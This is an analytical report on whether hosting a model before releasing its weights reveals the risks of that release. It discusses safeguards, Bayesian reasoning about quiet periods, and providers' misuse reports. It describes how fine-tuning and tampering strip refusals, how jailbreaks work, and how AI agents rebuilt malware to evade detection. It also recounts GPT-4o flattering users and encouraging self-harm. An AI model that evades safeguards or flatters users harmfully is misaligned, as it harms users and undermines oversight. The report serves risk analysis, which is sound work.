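# Whether a period of hosted deployment reveals the risks of releasing a model's weights

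## Hosted models, downloadable weights and the time between them

An AI developer can keep a language model on its own servers and let the public use it through an app or a programming interface, or it can publish the model as a file that anyone may download. Some developers do both, opening the hosted service first and publishing the file weeks or months later. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, chose a version of this order in August 2026 for GLM-5.3, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held the file back for two weeks of safety work and meanwhile let only selected security partners use the model.

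Developers and governments often cite safety as a reason to offer a model in hosted form before releasing its weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) said in its report on open models that staged release allows time for safety research and for risks at one stage to become apparent before access widens. Whether hosted use can reveal the risks of releasing the weights depends on what changes once people can download them.

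### What a download contains

The core of a language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software repeatedly runs the model over enormous amounts of text, compares its predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Almost everything the finished model can do is stored in the weights.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion weights, fits in a file of about 61 gigabytes and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. Training it took 2.1 million processor-hours. Someone who downloads the file gets the trained model for the cost of the bandwidth.

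In hosted deployment, the model's weights stay with the provider. Users send inputs and receive outputs, but the model runs on machines they cannot inspect. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. People often call these models "open source", though most developers who publish weights do not release their training data or training code.

There are steps between these two. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, distinguished six levels along a spectrum: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to the model directly.) Staged access describes how access changes over time, while the other five describe what a user has at a given moment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*,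 a review by more than 100 experts, has a later version of the list that omits staged access and adds hosted fine-tuning. The table below draws on both.

| Form of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted application | Enter inputs and read outputs in the provider's app | Midjourney |
| API | Send requests from other software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
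| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen data while the provider keeps the weights | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run, change and pass on the model | DeepSeek's R1 |
| Fully open | All of that, with the training data and code as well | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

A person can download a model's weights without being able to run them. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally, even in compressed form, takes at least eight top-end processors, which cost about $200,000 before the servers. The largest open models are larger still, and a user without such machines has to rent them or use another company's hosted copy. The number of people who can run a very large model themselves on the day of release may therefore be small, but they are free to share what they make from it.

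### Safeguards around the model and safeguards inside it

Suppose a user of a hosted service asks for help attacking a computer network. A filter may catch the request before the model processes it. If the request gets through, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. If the model answers, a second filter may block the output. Whatever the outcome, the provider may log the exchange under the user's account, which it can close.

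Only the refusal is an in-model safeguard. It results from training and is stored in the weights. The rest are system-level safeguards, which are software and staff procedures that the provider runs around the model. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) named the main ones as filtering queries, restricting outputs, monitoring for misuse and revoking access.

Downloaded weights therefore include the model's refusals but not the other safeguards. OpenAI normally publishes a "system card" for a hosted product, but it called the gpt-oss document a "model card", reasoning that other people would build the systems. It also warned businesses that some of them would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections of its hosted models.

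A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such tools can be very valuable. But a filter is a separate program, and nobody can make the recipient run it. System-level safeguards "do not travel" in this sense, even though their code can be copied.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Beijing-based group Concordia AI with Z.ai, slightly overstates the case when it calls safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. The framework also recommends removing hazardous material from the training data, and a model trained without that material lacks the knowledge wherever it runs, at least until someone supplies it. OpenAI filtered the gpt-oss training data in this way, especially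 for hazardous biological knowledge. Still, for most models, the protection that comes with the download is mainly their training to refuse harmful requests.

Safeguards on hosted models also fail. Users get past refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts worded so that the model answers requests it would normally decline. But a provider that hosts the model may notice, and can then change the filter, retrain the model or close the user's account.

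### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on data that someone has chosen. In the simplest case, the data are questions paired with the answers that person wants. The software runs the model on each question, measures how far its output is from the wanted answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer. The procedure is the same as in the original training, but it uses far less data and costs far less. People use it to teach a model a minority language, or to improve its legal drafting or medical note-writing.

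The procedure works the same way whatever the examples contain, so if the questions are dangerous requests and the answers comply with them, the model learns to comply. Withers pointed out that this can take little effort because safety training has largely failed to remove the underlying capabilities. A model that refuses to explain something often still has the explanation in its weights, so the fine-tuning only has to undo the refusal.

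Fine-tuning can also add abilities that the released model lacked. Withers gave the example of a state that trains an open model on its private collection of software exploits, which rarely appear in public training data. This differs from removing refusals, which exposes what the model could already do, and the difference matters for judging a release. How much ability the training adds depends on the new material as well as on the model.

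A user can also change a model by deleting some of its weights, merging it with another model, or altering its internal activity while it runs. "Tampering" covers all of these methods, including fine-tuning. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, so users can do a limited form of it without downloading the weights.

### What only a holder of the weights can do

Casper and colleagues list six reasons why the risks of open-weight models are hard to manage. Two concern the difficulty outsiders have tracing a model's origins and its spread. The other four are things people can do once they have the weights, but could not do while the model was hosted, or could do only on the provider's terms.

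People who download the weights can leave out every safeguard outside the model. This takes no more skill than running the model.

People who have the weights can also change the model using any data and method they choose, and can keep trying until they run out of money. The provider of a hosted fine-tuning service may screen the training data, restrict the methods and test the resulting model.

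A hosted provider can search its logs for abuse, and sometimes finds it, but a developer has no such logs for weights that people download and run themselves. OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that it and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in cyber operations. If the weights had been public, OpenAI wrote, the same groups could have run the models on their own hardware without ever dealing with the company. This privacy also has legitimate uses, and a hospital may want an open model because it can then keep patient data on site.

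Finally, downloadable weights can be copied, so a developer cannot recall them. When testers found in April 2025 that an update had made the hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering and had led it to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month, as Casper and colleagues found. Platforms such as Hugging Face can remove a model, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* this is a real obstacle for casual users, but removal does not delete the copies already on private disks.

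Other authors divide the list differently. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) takes five properties, including broader access, from earlier work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, and has no separate entry for disabling filters. The lists largely overlap, and the number of entries matters little.

These possibilities compound. Removing the refusals from a very large model may require skilled people and expensive machines, but as Tse and colleagues note, one capable team can do it and republish the result, and ordinary users can then download a version without the safeguards. The average user's skill is therefore a poor guide to which versions they will be able to get.

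### Two meanings of "staged release"

The usual name for a gradual approach is "staged release", and it has meant two different things.

OpenAI used staged release in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model that it built in four sizes and published from smallest to largest over nine months. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that larger models tend to perform better, so what people did with the smaller ones could inform the decision about releasing the larger ones. Each stage was itself an open-weight release, so from the first month outsiders could fine-tune a GPT-2 model and run it in private, although they did not yet have the strongest one.

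More recent writers usually mean widening access to a single model. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American company Thinking Machines describes a release that starts with API access for a limited group, widens to general access under monitoring, and may eventually include the weights, with hosted fine-tuning as a possible intermediate step. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed a similar order, starting with research papers. In the paper's description, the weights follow "once safety is better understood". Casper and colleagues also describe partial access before a full release.

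The literature doesn't always distinguish the two. Solaiman's 2023 gradient lists GPT-2 under the same heading as Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI hosted before it released the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes staging as release to "progressively larger groups", without specifying what the groups receive. The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn from the early stages, because GPT-2's stages changed the model and kept the form of access the same, whereas the newer practice changes the form of access to more or less the same model.

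This report concerns the newer practice of hosting a model before publishing its weights. The "closed period" is the time between a model's hosted launch and the publication of its weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had a closed period before its weights became downloadable in July 2026.

### The question

A closed period can be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing from users. The developer may need the time to finish its own tests, or it may want to give defenders a head start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models several policies, including one that gives selected defenders early access so that they can put protection in place before the general release.

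The narrower claim to examine is that experience with a model before its weights are released is evidence about the risks of releasing them. Thinking Machines recommends monitored public access as a way to assess misuse patterns "that may appear once controls come off". OpenAI similarly told NTIA that the absence of significant misuse at the earlier stages of GPT-2's release had given it the confidence to publish the full model. The question is whether a closed period with little observed misuse gives reason to think that releasing the weights later is safe.

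"Quiet" here means that the provider watched how people used the hosted model and found no serious misuse, and no dangerous behaviour that it failed to fix. A release is "safe" if its marginal risk is small enough to accept. Marginal risk is the risk that publishing the weights adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible, and it is the usual standard because no release is free of all risk. NTIA adopted this standard with the caution that one unsafe open model does not make it wise to distribute another. People will disagree about how small the marginal risk must be.

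"Give reason to think" can be made exact too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a release is safe change after a quiet period as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(quiet, if the release is safe) / P(quiet, if the release is dangerous)

A hosted period with few signs of trouble is evidence in favour of release only to the extent that a model dangerous to release would probably have shown more of them. If the hosted service would have looked the same either way, the lack of trouble is no evidence of safety, however many people used the model. If the danger would very likely have shown itself on the hosted service, even a short period without trouble is strong evidence. The strength of the evidence can differ from one danger to another. For example, a tendency to give bad medical advice would leave very different traces in a provider's logs from a capacity to assist with a biological weapon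 once the refusals are removed.

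## The argument that hosted use gives the wrong kind of evidence

Official guidance has encouraged developers to host a model first and learn from the experience. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) suggests offering a model through an API "to understand its impacts" before publishing the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, releasing a model in stages can help identify malfunctions and vulnerabilities before it is widely available. Casper and colleagues add that staged release lets developers adjust their safeguards and release plans.

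One can accept all of this and still reject the inference that publishing the weights is probably safe because nothing bad happened while the provider hosted the model. The argument against that inference has four steps.

1. Some dangers of an open-weight release arise only when people have the weights.
2. A hosted interface does not give people the weights.
3. So those dangers would not appear during the closed period, even if they were real.
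4. So a closed period in which they do not appear is only weak evidence that they are absent.

### Which dangers need the weights

Removed refusals and harmful fine-tuning are the usual examples, but Tse and colleagues describe others that involve less effort or no ill intent. A hosted provider can watermark everything its model produces so that others can recognise it as machine-made, but someone who runs the weights at home can leave the watermark out. A company can also weaken an open model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on its own harmless data, and then build a product on the result.

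Some dangers arise even when the weights aren't released. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. A model can lie to its users or delete files they wanted to keep while running on the provider's servers, so the argument gives no reason to discount evidence of that kind of behaviour from a hosted period.

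A sceptic could say that hardly any misuse strictly requires the weights, because people jailbreak hosted models and a successful jailbreak gives them much of what a model without refusals would. This is a fair objection to the word "only" in the first premise. But a provider can block a known jailbreak, and it can't stop a modified copy of the weights from complying. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals appeared after OpenAI published it. The premise holds if it covers misuse that the weights make much easier or more reliable, as well as misuse that is impossible without them.

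### What a hosted interface withholds

The second premise is true of a chat app or an ordinary API, but less true of hosted fine-tuning, which gives users some power to change the model. Casper and colleagues point out that several experiments that stripped safeguards through fine-tuning used hosted services. They also expect that a developer who offers hosted fine-tuning as a step towards release would typically let users train on any data, because the aim is to see realistic misuse. A hosted period of this kind withholds much less from users than one that offers only an API, although the provider still keeps the weights and the logs.

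GPT-2 is a poor precedent for releasing a model's weights after a period of hosted use, because OpenAI published weights at every stage. OpenAI's evidence was limited mainly by the differences between the smaller models and the largest one. A developer that has offered a single model through an API for six months has evidence about the model it would release, but only from hosted use.

The developer has the weights, so it can fine-tune the model for harm during the closed period and may learn a lot from this. But it could run the same tests without hosting the model for anyone, so the results are not evidence from hosted use.

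### Whether the dangers would stay out of sight

The first two premises don't quite establish the third step, because a danger that depends on access to the weights can still show signs during hosted use. For example, a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen if its refusals were removed would probably also be unusually useful to legitimate biologists, and a provider might notice this. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists the benign use of models in biology laboratories as one possible source of evidence about misuse, but cautions that the quality of the inference depends on how similar the benign task is to the harmful one.

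So experiments can partly answer how much a model's responses to prompts reveal about what people could get from its weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight "unlearning" methods to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. These are forms of training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, and measured the results with multiple-choice questions.

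The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly, and guessing would give about 25%. The most successful unlearning method, representation rerouting, lowered the score to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Prompts worked better against another method, ELM, raising the score from 24% to 38%, but tampering raised it to 71%, so the knowledge was all still there. Only one method kept the score below 57% under tampering, and the resulting model had trouble writing fluently.

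Anyone who could only send prompts to the rerouted model would have had good reason to think that it had lost the knowledge. Two of the five prompt attacks even used the model's weights to search for effective wording, which users of a hosted model cannot do. Prompting can establish only a minimum for how dangerous a model is, so Che and colleagues describe the results of such tests as a lower bound on worst-case behaviour.

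The same experiments also provide the best reason not to dismiss hosted evidence. Across the models, the success of several tampering attacks correlated with the success of prompt attacks, and three factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the different attacks worked. If that carries over to larger models and to ordinary refusals, a model that withstands months of determined jailbreaking is somewhat more likely than others to withstand tampering. The correlation helps to rank models but, as the rerouted model shows, it doesn't reveal how much knowledge remains in any one of them.

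Tse and colleagues suggest that developers can infer how people misuse downloaded models from abuse of comparable hosted systems, though they add that this does not close the gap in visibility. They also report evidence that the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards grows with model size. If so, hosted behaviour is a worse guide to the risks of release for larger models, where the decision matters most.

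The third step is therefore too strong. Dangers that need the weights would often not appear in hosted use, or would appear only faintly. The argument still works with this weaker claim, though its strength depends on the danger.

| Risk | What a hosted provider can observe | What it cannot observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability in ordinary use | How well the model does the tasks that users bring, and the errors it makes | Tasks that nobody brings, and answers that the safeguards block |
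| Removed refusals | Attempts at jailbreaks, and the model's answers when they succeed | How the model would answer if it never refused |
| Fine-tuned capability | Nothing on an ordinary API; the training data and the results if it offers hosted fine-tuning | What people could add with private data, other methods and more effort |
| Unseen use | Misuse of its own service, when its monitoring catches it | What people do where nobody keeps logs, including those who avoid monitored services |
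| Irreversible spread | Nothing, because the public has no copies yet | How far copies and modified versions will travel |

The argument is strongest for risks that arise when people remove a model's refusals, fine-tune it to gain capabilities, or use it where the developer can't observe them. It is weak when applied to evidence about what a model can do in ordinary use, because hosted deployment is a good source of that evidence.

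A hosted period reveals nothing about irreversible spread, but there is little to discover, since a developer already knows that it cannot recall the weights after release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* concludes that everything done before release therefore matters more. Irreversibility makes a mistake more harmful, so it is a reason to demand better evidence about the other risks.

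### How much a quiet period is worth

The last step, from "would not appear" to "weak evidence", follows from Bayes' rule. A quiet period multiplies the odds that the release is safe by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a quiet period if the release is safe divided by its probability if the release is dangerous.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that before the closed period there is a 30% chance that releasing the weights would be dangerous. The odds of safety are then 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1. Suppose also that most of the possible dangers require access to the weights, so that even a model that is dangerous to release would have a quiet period with probability 0.95. A model that is safe to release would have a quiet period with probability 0.99, since a provider will occasionally find serious trouble on its own service even when publishing the weights would add no unacceptable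 risk.

The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. Multiplying 2.33 by 1.04 gives odds of 2.43 to 1 against danger, or a 29% chance of danger, which is about one percentage point lower than before the closed period.

Suppose that evaluators test the weights directly, catching 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flagging 10% of safe ones. A dangerous model passes with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.9, so a pass multiplies the odds of safety by 4.5. The probability that the model is dangerous falls from 30% to about 9%. The table shows this probability after each outcome of the closed period and of the test, starting from 30% each time.

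| Outcome (all numbers invented) | Probability if release is dangerous | Probability if release is safe | Chance of danger afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet closed period | 0.95 | 0.99 | 29% |
| Serious trouble in the closed period | 0.05 | 0.01 | 68% |
| Passed test | 0.20 | 0.90 | 9% |
| Failed test | 0.80 | 0.10 | 77% |

The test does better here only because of its assumed catch rate. If it caught 20% of dangerous models instead of 80%, a model that passed would still have a 28% chance of being dangerous, which is hardly an improvement on waiting. If a dangerous model had only a 0.2 probability of causing no visible trouble during the closed period, a period without trouble would bring the chance of danger down to 8%. Anyone defending hosted use as evidence should therefore explain why a dangerous model would probably have caused visible trouble.

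A period without serious misuse can still be evidence of safety. If dangerous models would probably have led to a catastrophe by now, the lack of one counts in favour of the models already released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety", which goes too far as a general rule. Its better point is that capabilities are advancing quickly, so a good record for earlier models may not carry over to the next one.

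Tests can also miss some risks. OpenAI told NTIA that it can learn only so much in a laboratory, because it cannot predict all the ways people will abuse its technology. This is a serious reason to value real use, since a large and varied public may find a kind of misuse that no evaluator thought to test. But it supports using both sources of evidence, and a hosted period without apparent misuse is still no substitute for testing the weights.

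Careful defenders of staged release do not treat hosted use as a test of the risks of releasing weights. Thinking Machines holds that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard once the weights are public. It based its decision to release its Inkling models on internal evaluations, outside testers and an adversarial fine-tuning test. The U.S. AI Safety Institute likewise tells developers to consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to the weights, when they test their safeguards. The argument does not refute these positions, but it does apply to a developer that skips such tests and cites months of uneventful hosting instead.

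### Why waiting longer may not help

A developer could collect more of this weak evidence, but it would accumulate slowly. Suppose that the probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 apply to a single month and that the months are independent, so a dangerous model that caused no trouble in January is just as likely to cause trouble in February. Each quiet month then multiplies the odds of safety by 1.04. Six quiet months multiply them by 1.28, which lowers the chance of danger from 30% to about 25%. Matching the evidence from the single passed test would take 37 quiet months, or about three years.

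Even this overstates the evidence from repeated quiet months, because the months are not independent if hosted use misses the same dangers every time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine out of ten dangerous models are dangerous only in ways that need the weights. When hosted, these models have the same 0.99 probability of a quiet month as safe models. The remaining one in ten also causes trouble when hosted, and has only a 0.59 probability of a quiet month. The average over all dangerous models is still 0.95, so the first quiet month still lowers the chance of danger to 29%.

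After six quiet months, however, the chance that the release is dangerous is still about 28%, and further waiting cannot bring it below 27.8%. The early months rule out the dangerous models that would have caused visible trouble. After that, another quiet month is likely whether or not the release is dangerous.

The limit has a simple form. Let *b* be the share of dangerous models whose danger hosted use cannot reveal:

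lowest possible odds of danger = *b* × odds of danger at the start

With *b* at 0.9 and starting odds of 3 to 7, the chance of danger cannot fall below 27.8%. With *b* at 0.5, a long enough quiet period could lower it to about 18%. Much of the disagreement about closed periods is about the value of *b*. Someone who expects abuse of the hosted service to reveal most dangerous models will set *b* low and can reasonably find a long quiet period reassuring, while someone who worries mainly about fine-tuning with private data will set it close to 1.

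A developer can lower *b* by changing the kind of access, but not by extending the same access for more months. Offering hosted fine-tuning, or giving outside researchers the weights under controlled conditions, exposes dangers that API access does not reveal. The exception is when users need months to learn what a model can do, or when new jailbreaks turn up late. The fifth month could then reveal more than the first.

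Thinking Machines points out that waiting may also reduce the risk itself, for instance by giving defenders time to repair software that the model could have attacked. But that benefit doesn't depend on what users do with the hosted model.

### Why trouble counts for more than quiet

In the invented example, a quiet closed period lowers the estimated chance of danger from 30% to 29%, while serious trouble raises it to 68%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is before the period begins, must equal the starting estimate of 30%. Trouble has only about a 2% chance of occurring in the example, so it can move the estimate a long way, while a quiet period, which has a 98% chance, can barely move it.

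Another reason does not depend on the choice of numbers. Someone with the weights can generally give the model the same inputs as a hosted user, without the filters or account checks. If people did serious harm despite those protections, others could probably do at least as much without them. Hosted misuse therefore sets a minimum for the harm the weights make possible. Serious misuse can be enough to decide against release, but finding little misuse leaves the question open, because the weights may still allow far more harm.

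Harm on a hosted service is not conclusive evidence that releasing the weights would be dangerous, though. The harm may have depended on something the provider supplied with the model, such as a search tool or a large amount of computing power. People may also have already been able to do the same harm with other downloadable models, in which case it shows little about marginal risk.

The provider may also have fixed the problem before release. If it retrained the model, the published weights will include the change, although someone may be able to undo it. If it added a filter, reports of the problem on the hosted service can stop while the weights remain unchanged. A developer that then counts the problem as solved would be treating the filter's results as evidence about the model.

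## What months of hosted use do show

OpenAI, which both hosts models and publishes weights, made a broad case for learning from use in its 2024 comment to NTIA. It described its approach as "iterative deployment", which means gradually releasing more capable AI so that people can benefit from it while society adjusts. The company said it had seen benefits from this approach "across both product releases and weight releases".

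Its main example of a hosted model is GPT-3. In 2020 OpenAI offered the model only through an API, partly to earn money and partly because it could not predict how people would use the model. The API let OpenAI widen access over time and restrict it again if a use proved harmful. OpenAI told NTIA that several years of hosting had taught it a good deal about how people misuse models at GPT-3's level.

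These are good reasons to host a model, but OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind the API, so GPT-3 is not an example of hosted use leading to a release of weights. OpenAI told NTIA that a developer releasing weights should also test a reasonable range of the ways a malicious user could modify the model, including fine-tuning.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that full public access is valuable for understanding what a model can do, and that limiting access to a few selected partners probably loses most of that benefit. The essay compares releasing a model with keeping it inside the company, so it doesn't settle anything about weights, and it concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. But if it is right about what the public can discover, a developer that hosts a model for everyone before publishing the weights will learn things its own staff would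 have missed.

### Faults that ordinary users run into

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI introduced a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI did not catch this before launch. The update did well in automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

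The fault became obvious within about two days of the full launch. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Casper and colleagues credit outside evaluators with finding the problem, while OpenAI mentions its own monitoring and user feedback.

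The update affected everyday conversations, so the fault appeared without anyone attacking the model or asking for anything unusual. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. With that many users, a fault of this kind would very probably be noticed within weeks, so if none is noticed in that time, that is good evidence that the model doesn't have one. A service with a few thousand users would need longer to provide the same evidence.

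Use alone was not enough to reveal the fault, though, because the small trial before the launch was also real use and its results were misleading. OpenAI thinks one cause of the fault was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A provider that relied mainly on such ratings to judge a model could host a sycophantic one for months and think it was doing well.

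OpenAI also learned that users were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, a use that had not been a main focus of its safety work. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this change. Some people will use a downloaded model in the same way, so the finding is relevant to releasing weights too.

### What people try to do with a model

Providers also learn from people who set out to cause harm. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators find suspicious activity through detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. They work out what the people involved were doing and, where the evidence allows, who they were. Anthropic then bans the accounts, shares what it has learned, and improves its policies, product safeguards and the classifiers that recognise harmful exchanges.

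Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud and surveillance to biological misuse. One espionage group, which Anthropic connects to the Russian state, had built automated workflows around its Claude models. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

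A developer can learn from such a case what people can do with a model once they build software around it, which the developer's own tests may not have covered. The lesson also applies to an open-weight release, because anyone can build similar software around a downloaded model. Anthropic points out that free tools such as PentAGI already provide much of that software.

Learning of this kind can take a long time. In November 2025, Anthropic described a similar method in a campaign that it suspected was state-sponsored. By September 2026, it had found the method among every type of attacker it investigated. A provider that stopped watching after a month would have missed most of that spread. This is a fair argument for a longer closed period, at least for models that people can use to automate attacks.

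OpenAI's 2026 misuse reports deal largely with influence operations. The October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) recounts that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America. Yet much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by local employees, who apparently did not know who was behind it. An investigation can also reach well beyond the model itself. The one described in OpenAI's August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), began with some AI-written social media posts and uncovered a fake think tank with a website full of copied academic work.

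These investigations can reveal what limits the harm. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI traced a batch of seven posts that a Russia-linked network had generated with a single prompt. Six appeared on X under different accounts. Their views ranged from 57 to more than 150,000, and OpenAI concluded that the difference probably came from the accounts' follower counts. If an operation's main difficulty is finding an audience, a model without safeguards won't solve that problem. Evidence from hosted use can therefore lower a developer's estimate of marginal risk, even for copies of the model it can't monitor.

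The same reasoning is less reassuring about hacking, because hacking was limited by a shortage of skilled labour, which a model can supply. Anthropic describes individuals who ran campaigns against several victims, work that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

Some misuse of hosted models has little bearing on the risks of releasing weights. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that people had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which others could use to train competing models. The earliest activity it describes dates from the first week of July. If the weights were public, people could run the model themselves and read its reasoning directly, without having to trick the service into revealing it. A developer that counted every incident during the hosted period would include some that don't matter for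 the release.

### What the misuse reports leave out

Providers publish only cases of misuse they detect, and only some of those. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel, so nobody can use them to estimate how common misuse is. Published cases show that certain kinds of misuse happen, but a short list doesn't mean there was little misuse.

A case from OpenAI's February report shows how easily a host can lose track of misuse. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other documents the user pasted in mentioned running open-weight models locally, including the Chinese models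 DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user came back for help with the paperwork. A more careful user would have left only the refused request on record, and the provider might have counted it as a success for its safeguards. The case doesn't clearly count for or against releasing another model. It suggests that people who are refused may turn to tools that won't refuse them, but also that they already have such tools, in which case another open model might add little. The campaign had little visible effect, and most of the posts that OpenAI found had attracted no response.

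Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and the only misuse it reports on them was one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic attributes this to safeguards that greatly reduce what these models will do for an attacker. For part of the period, it also allowed only selected organisations to use Mythos. Neither protection would apply to published weights, which makes this the hardest part of Anthropic's record to interpret.

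The better a hosted service's safeguards work, the less a lack of incidents reveals about the risk of releasing the weights, because even a dangerous model would probably cause few incidents behind good safeguards. Removing them to get better evidence would expose the public to the very harm being studied, so a responsible provider has to accept a less informative record. Blocked attempts can still show what people want from the model, and successful jailbreaks show a little of what they could get if the weights were released.

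### Which repairs survive publication

A developer that finds a flaw during the closed period can fix it before the release, but how much the fix helps afterwards depends on where the developer makes it.

| Repair during the closed period | Its effect after the weights are public |
| --- | --- |
| Closing a user's account | None on people who download the model |
| Adding a filter or improving a classifier | None, unless the recipient chooses to run a copy |
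| Changing the system prompt | None, unless the recipient uses the same instructions |
| Retraining the model or restoring an earlier version | The download includes the repair, which lasts until someone removes it |
| Fixing outside software that the model could attack | The fix still protects everyone who installs it |

OpenAI made two of these repairs to GPT-4o, changing the system prompt on a Sunday and replacing the weights the next day. If it had stopped after the first repair and then published the updated model's weights, everyone who downloaded them would have received the flattering model, even though users of OpenAI's own service had a better-behaved one.

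How long a repair in the weights lasts depends partly on whether anyone wants to undo it. Few people would deliberately make a model more sycophantic, although a company that trains its copy on customers' ratings might do so by accident. Attackers do want to remove refusals, and Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone safety training within dozens of steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Even if a developer spent the same months and used the same training methods on both problems, it would have much better reason to expect a fix for bad medical advice to last than a fix for weak refusals.

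Most of the improvements Anthropic lists after a misuse investigation change things outside the weights, such as classifiers and policies. To benefit from what it learned, a developer planning to publish the weights would have to retrain the model, warn the people at risk, or reconsider the release.

### Lead time for defenders

The benefit in the last row of the table doesn't depend on learning anything about the model's safety. OpenAI told NTIA that if a model posed severe risks, its developer could notify infrastructure providers or limit access to the API, which would give others time and motivation to prepare. It compared this to security researchers keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. The preparation need not involve AI, and OpenAI's examples for biological threats include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and public health systems that detect new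 outbreaks sooner.

Anthropic tried this with software in April 2026, when it started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important programs. At the launch, Anthropic said such abilities would soon spread, potentially to people with no commitment to using them safely. It was preparing defenders for other developers' models as well as its own, but a developer could run the same kind of project before publishing weights.

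Anthropic's one-month update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. An attacker can no longer use those flaws against people who have installed the new version, whatever model the attacker has.

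Repairs to open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, went much more slowly. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to its maintainers, who had patched 75. Some of the delay was normal, since the usual period before disclosure is 90 days, and Anthropic thought its count missed some patches. But the maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked the company to slow down.

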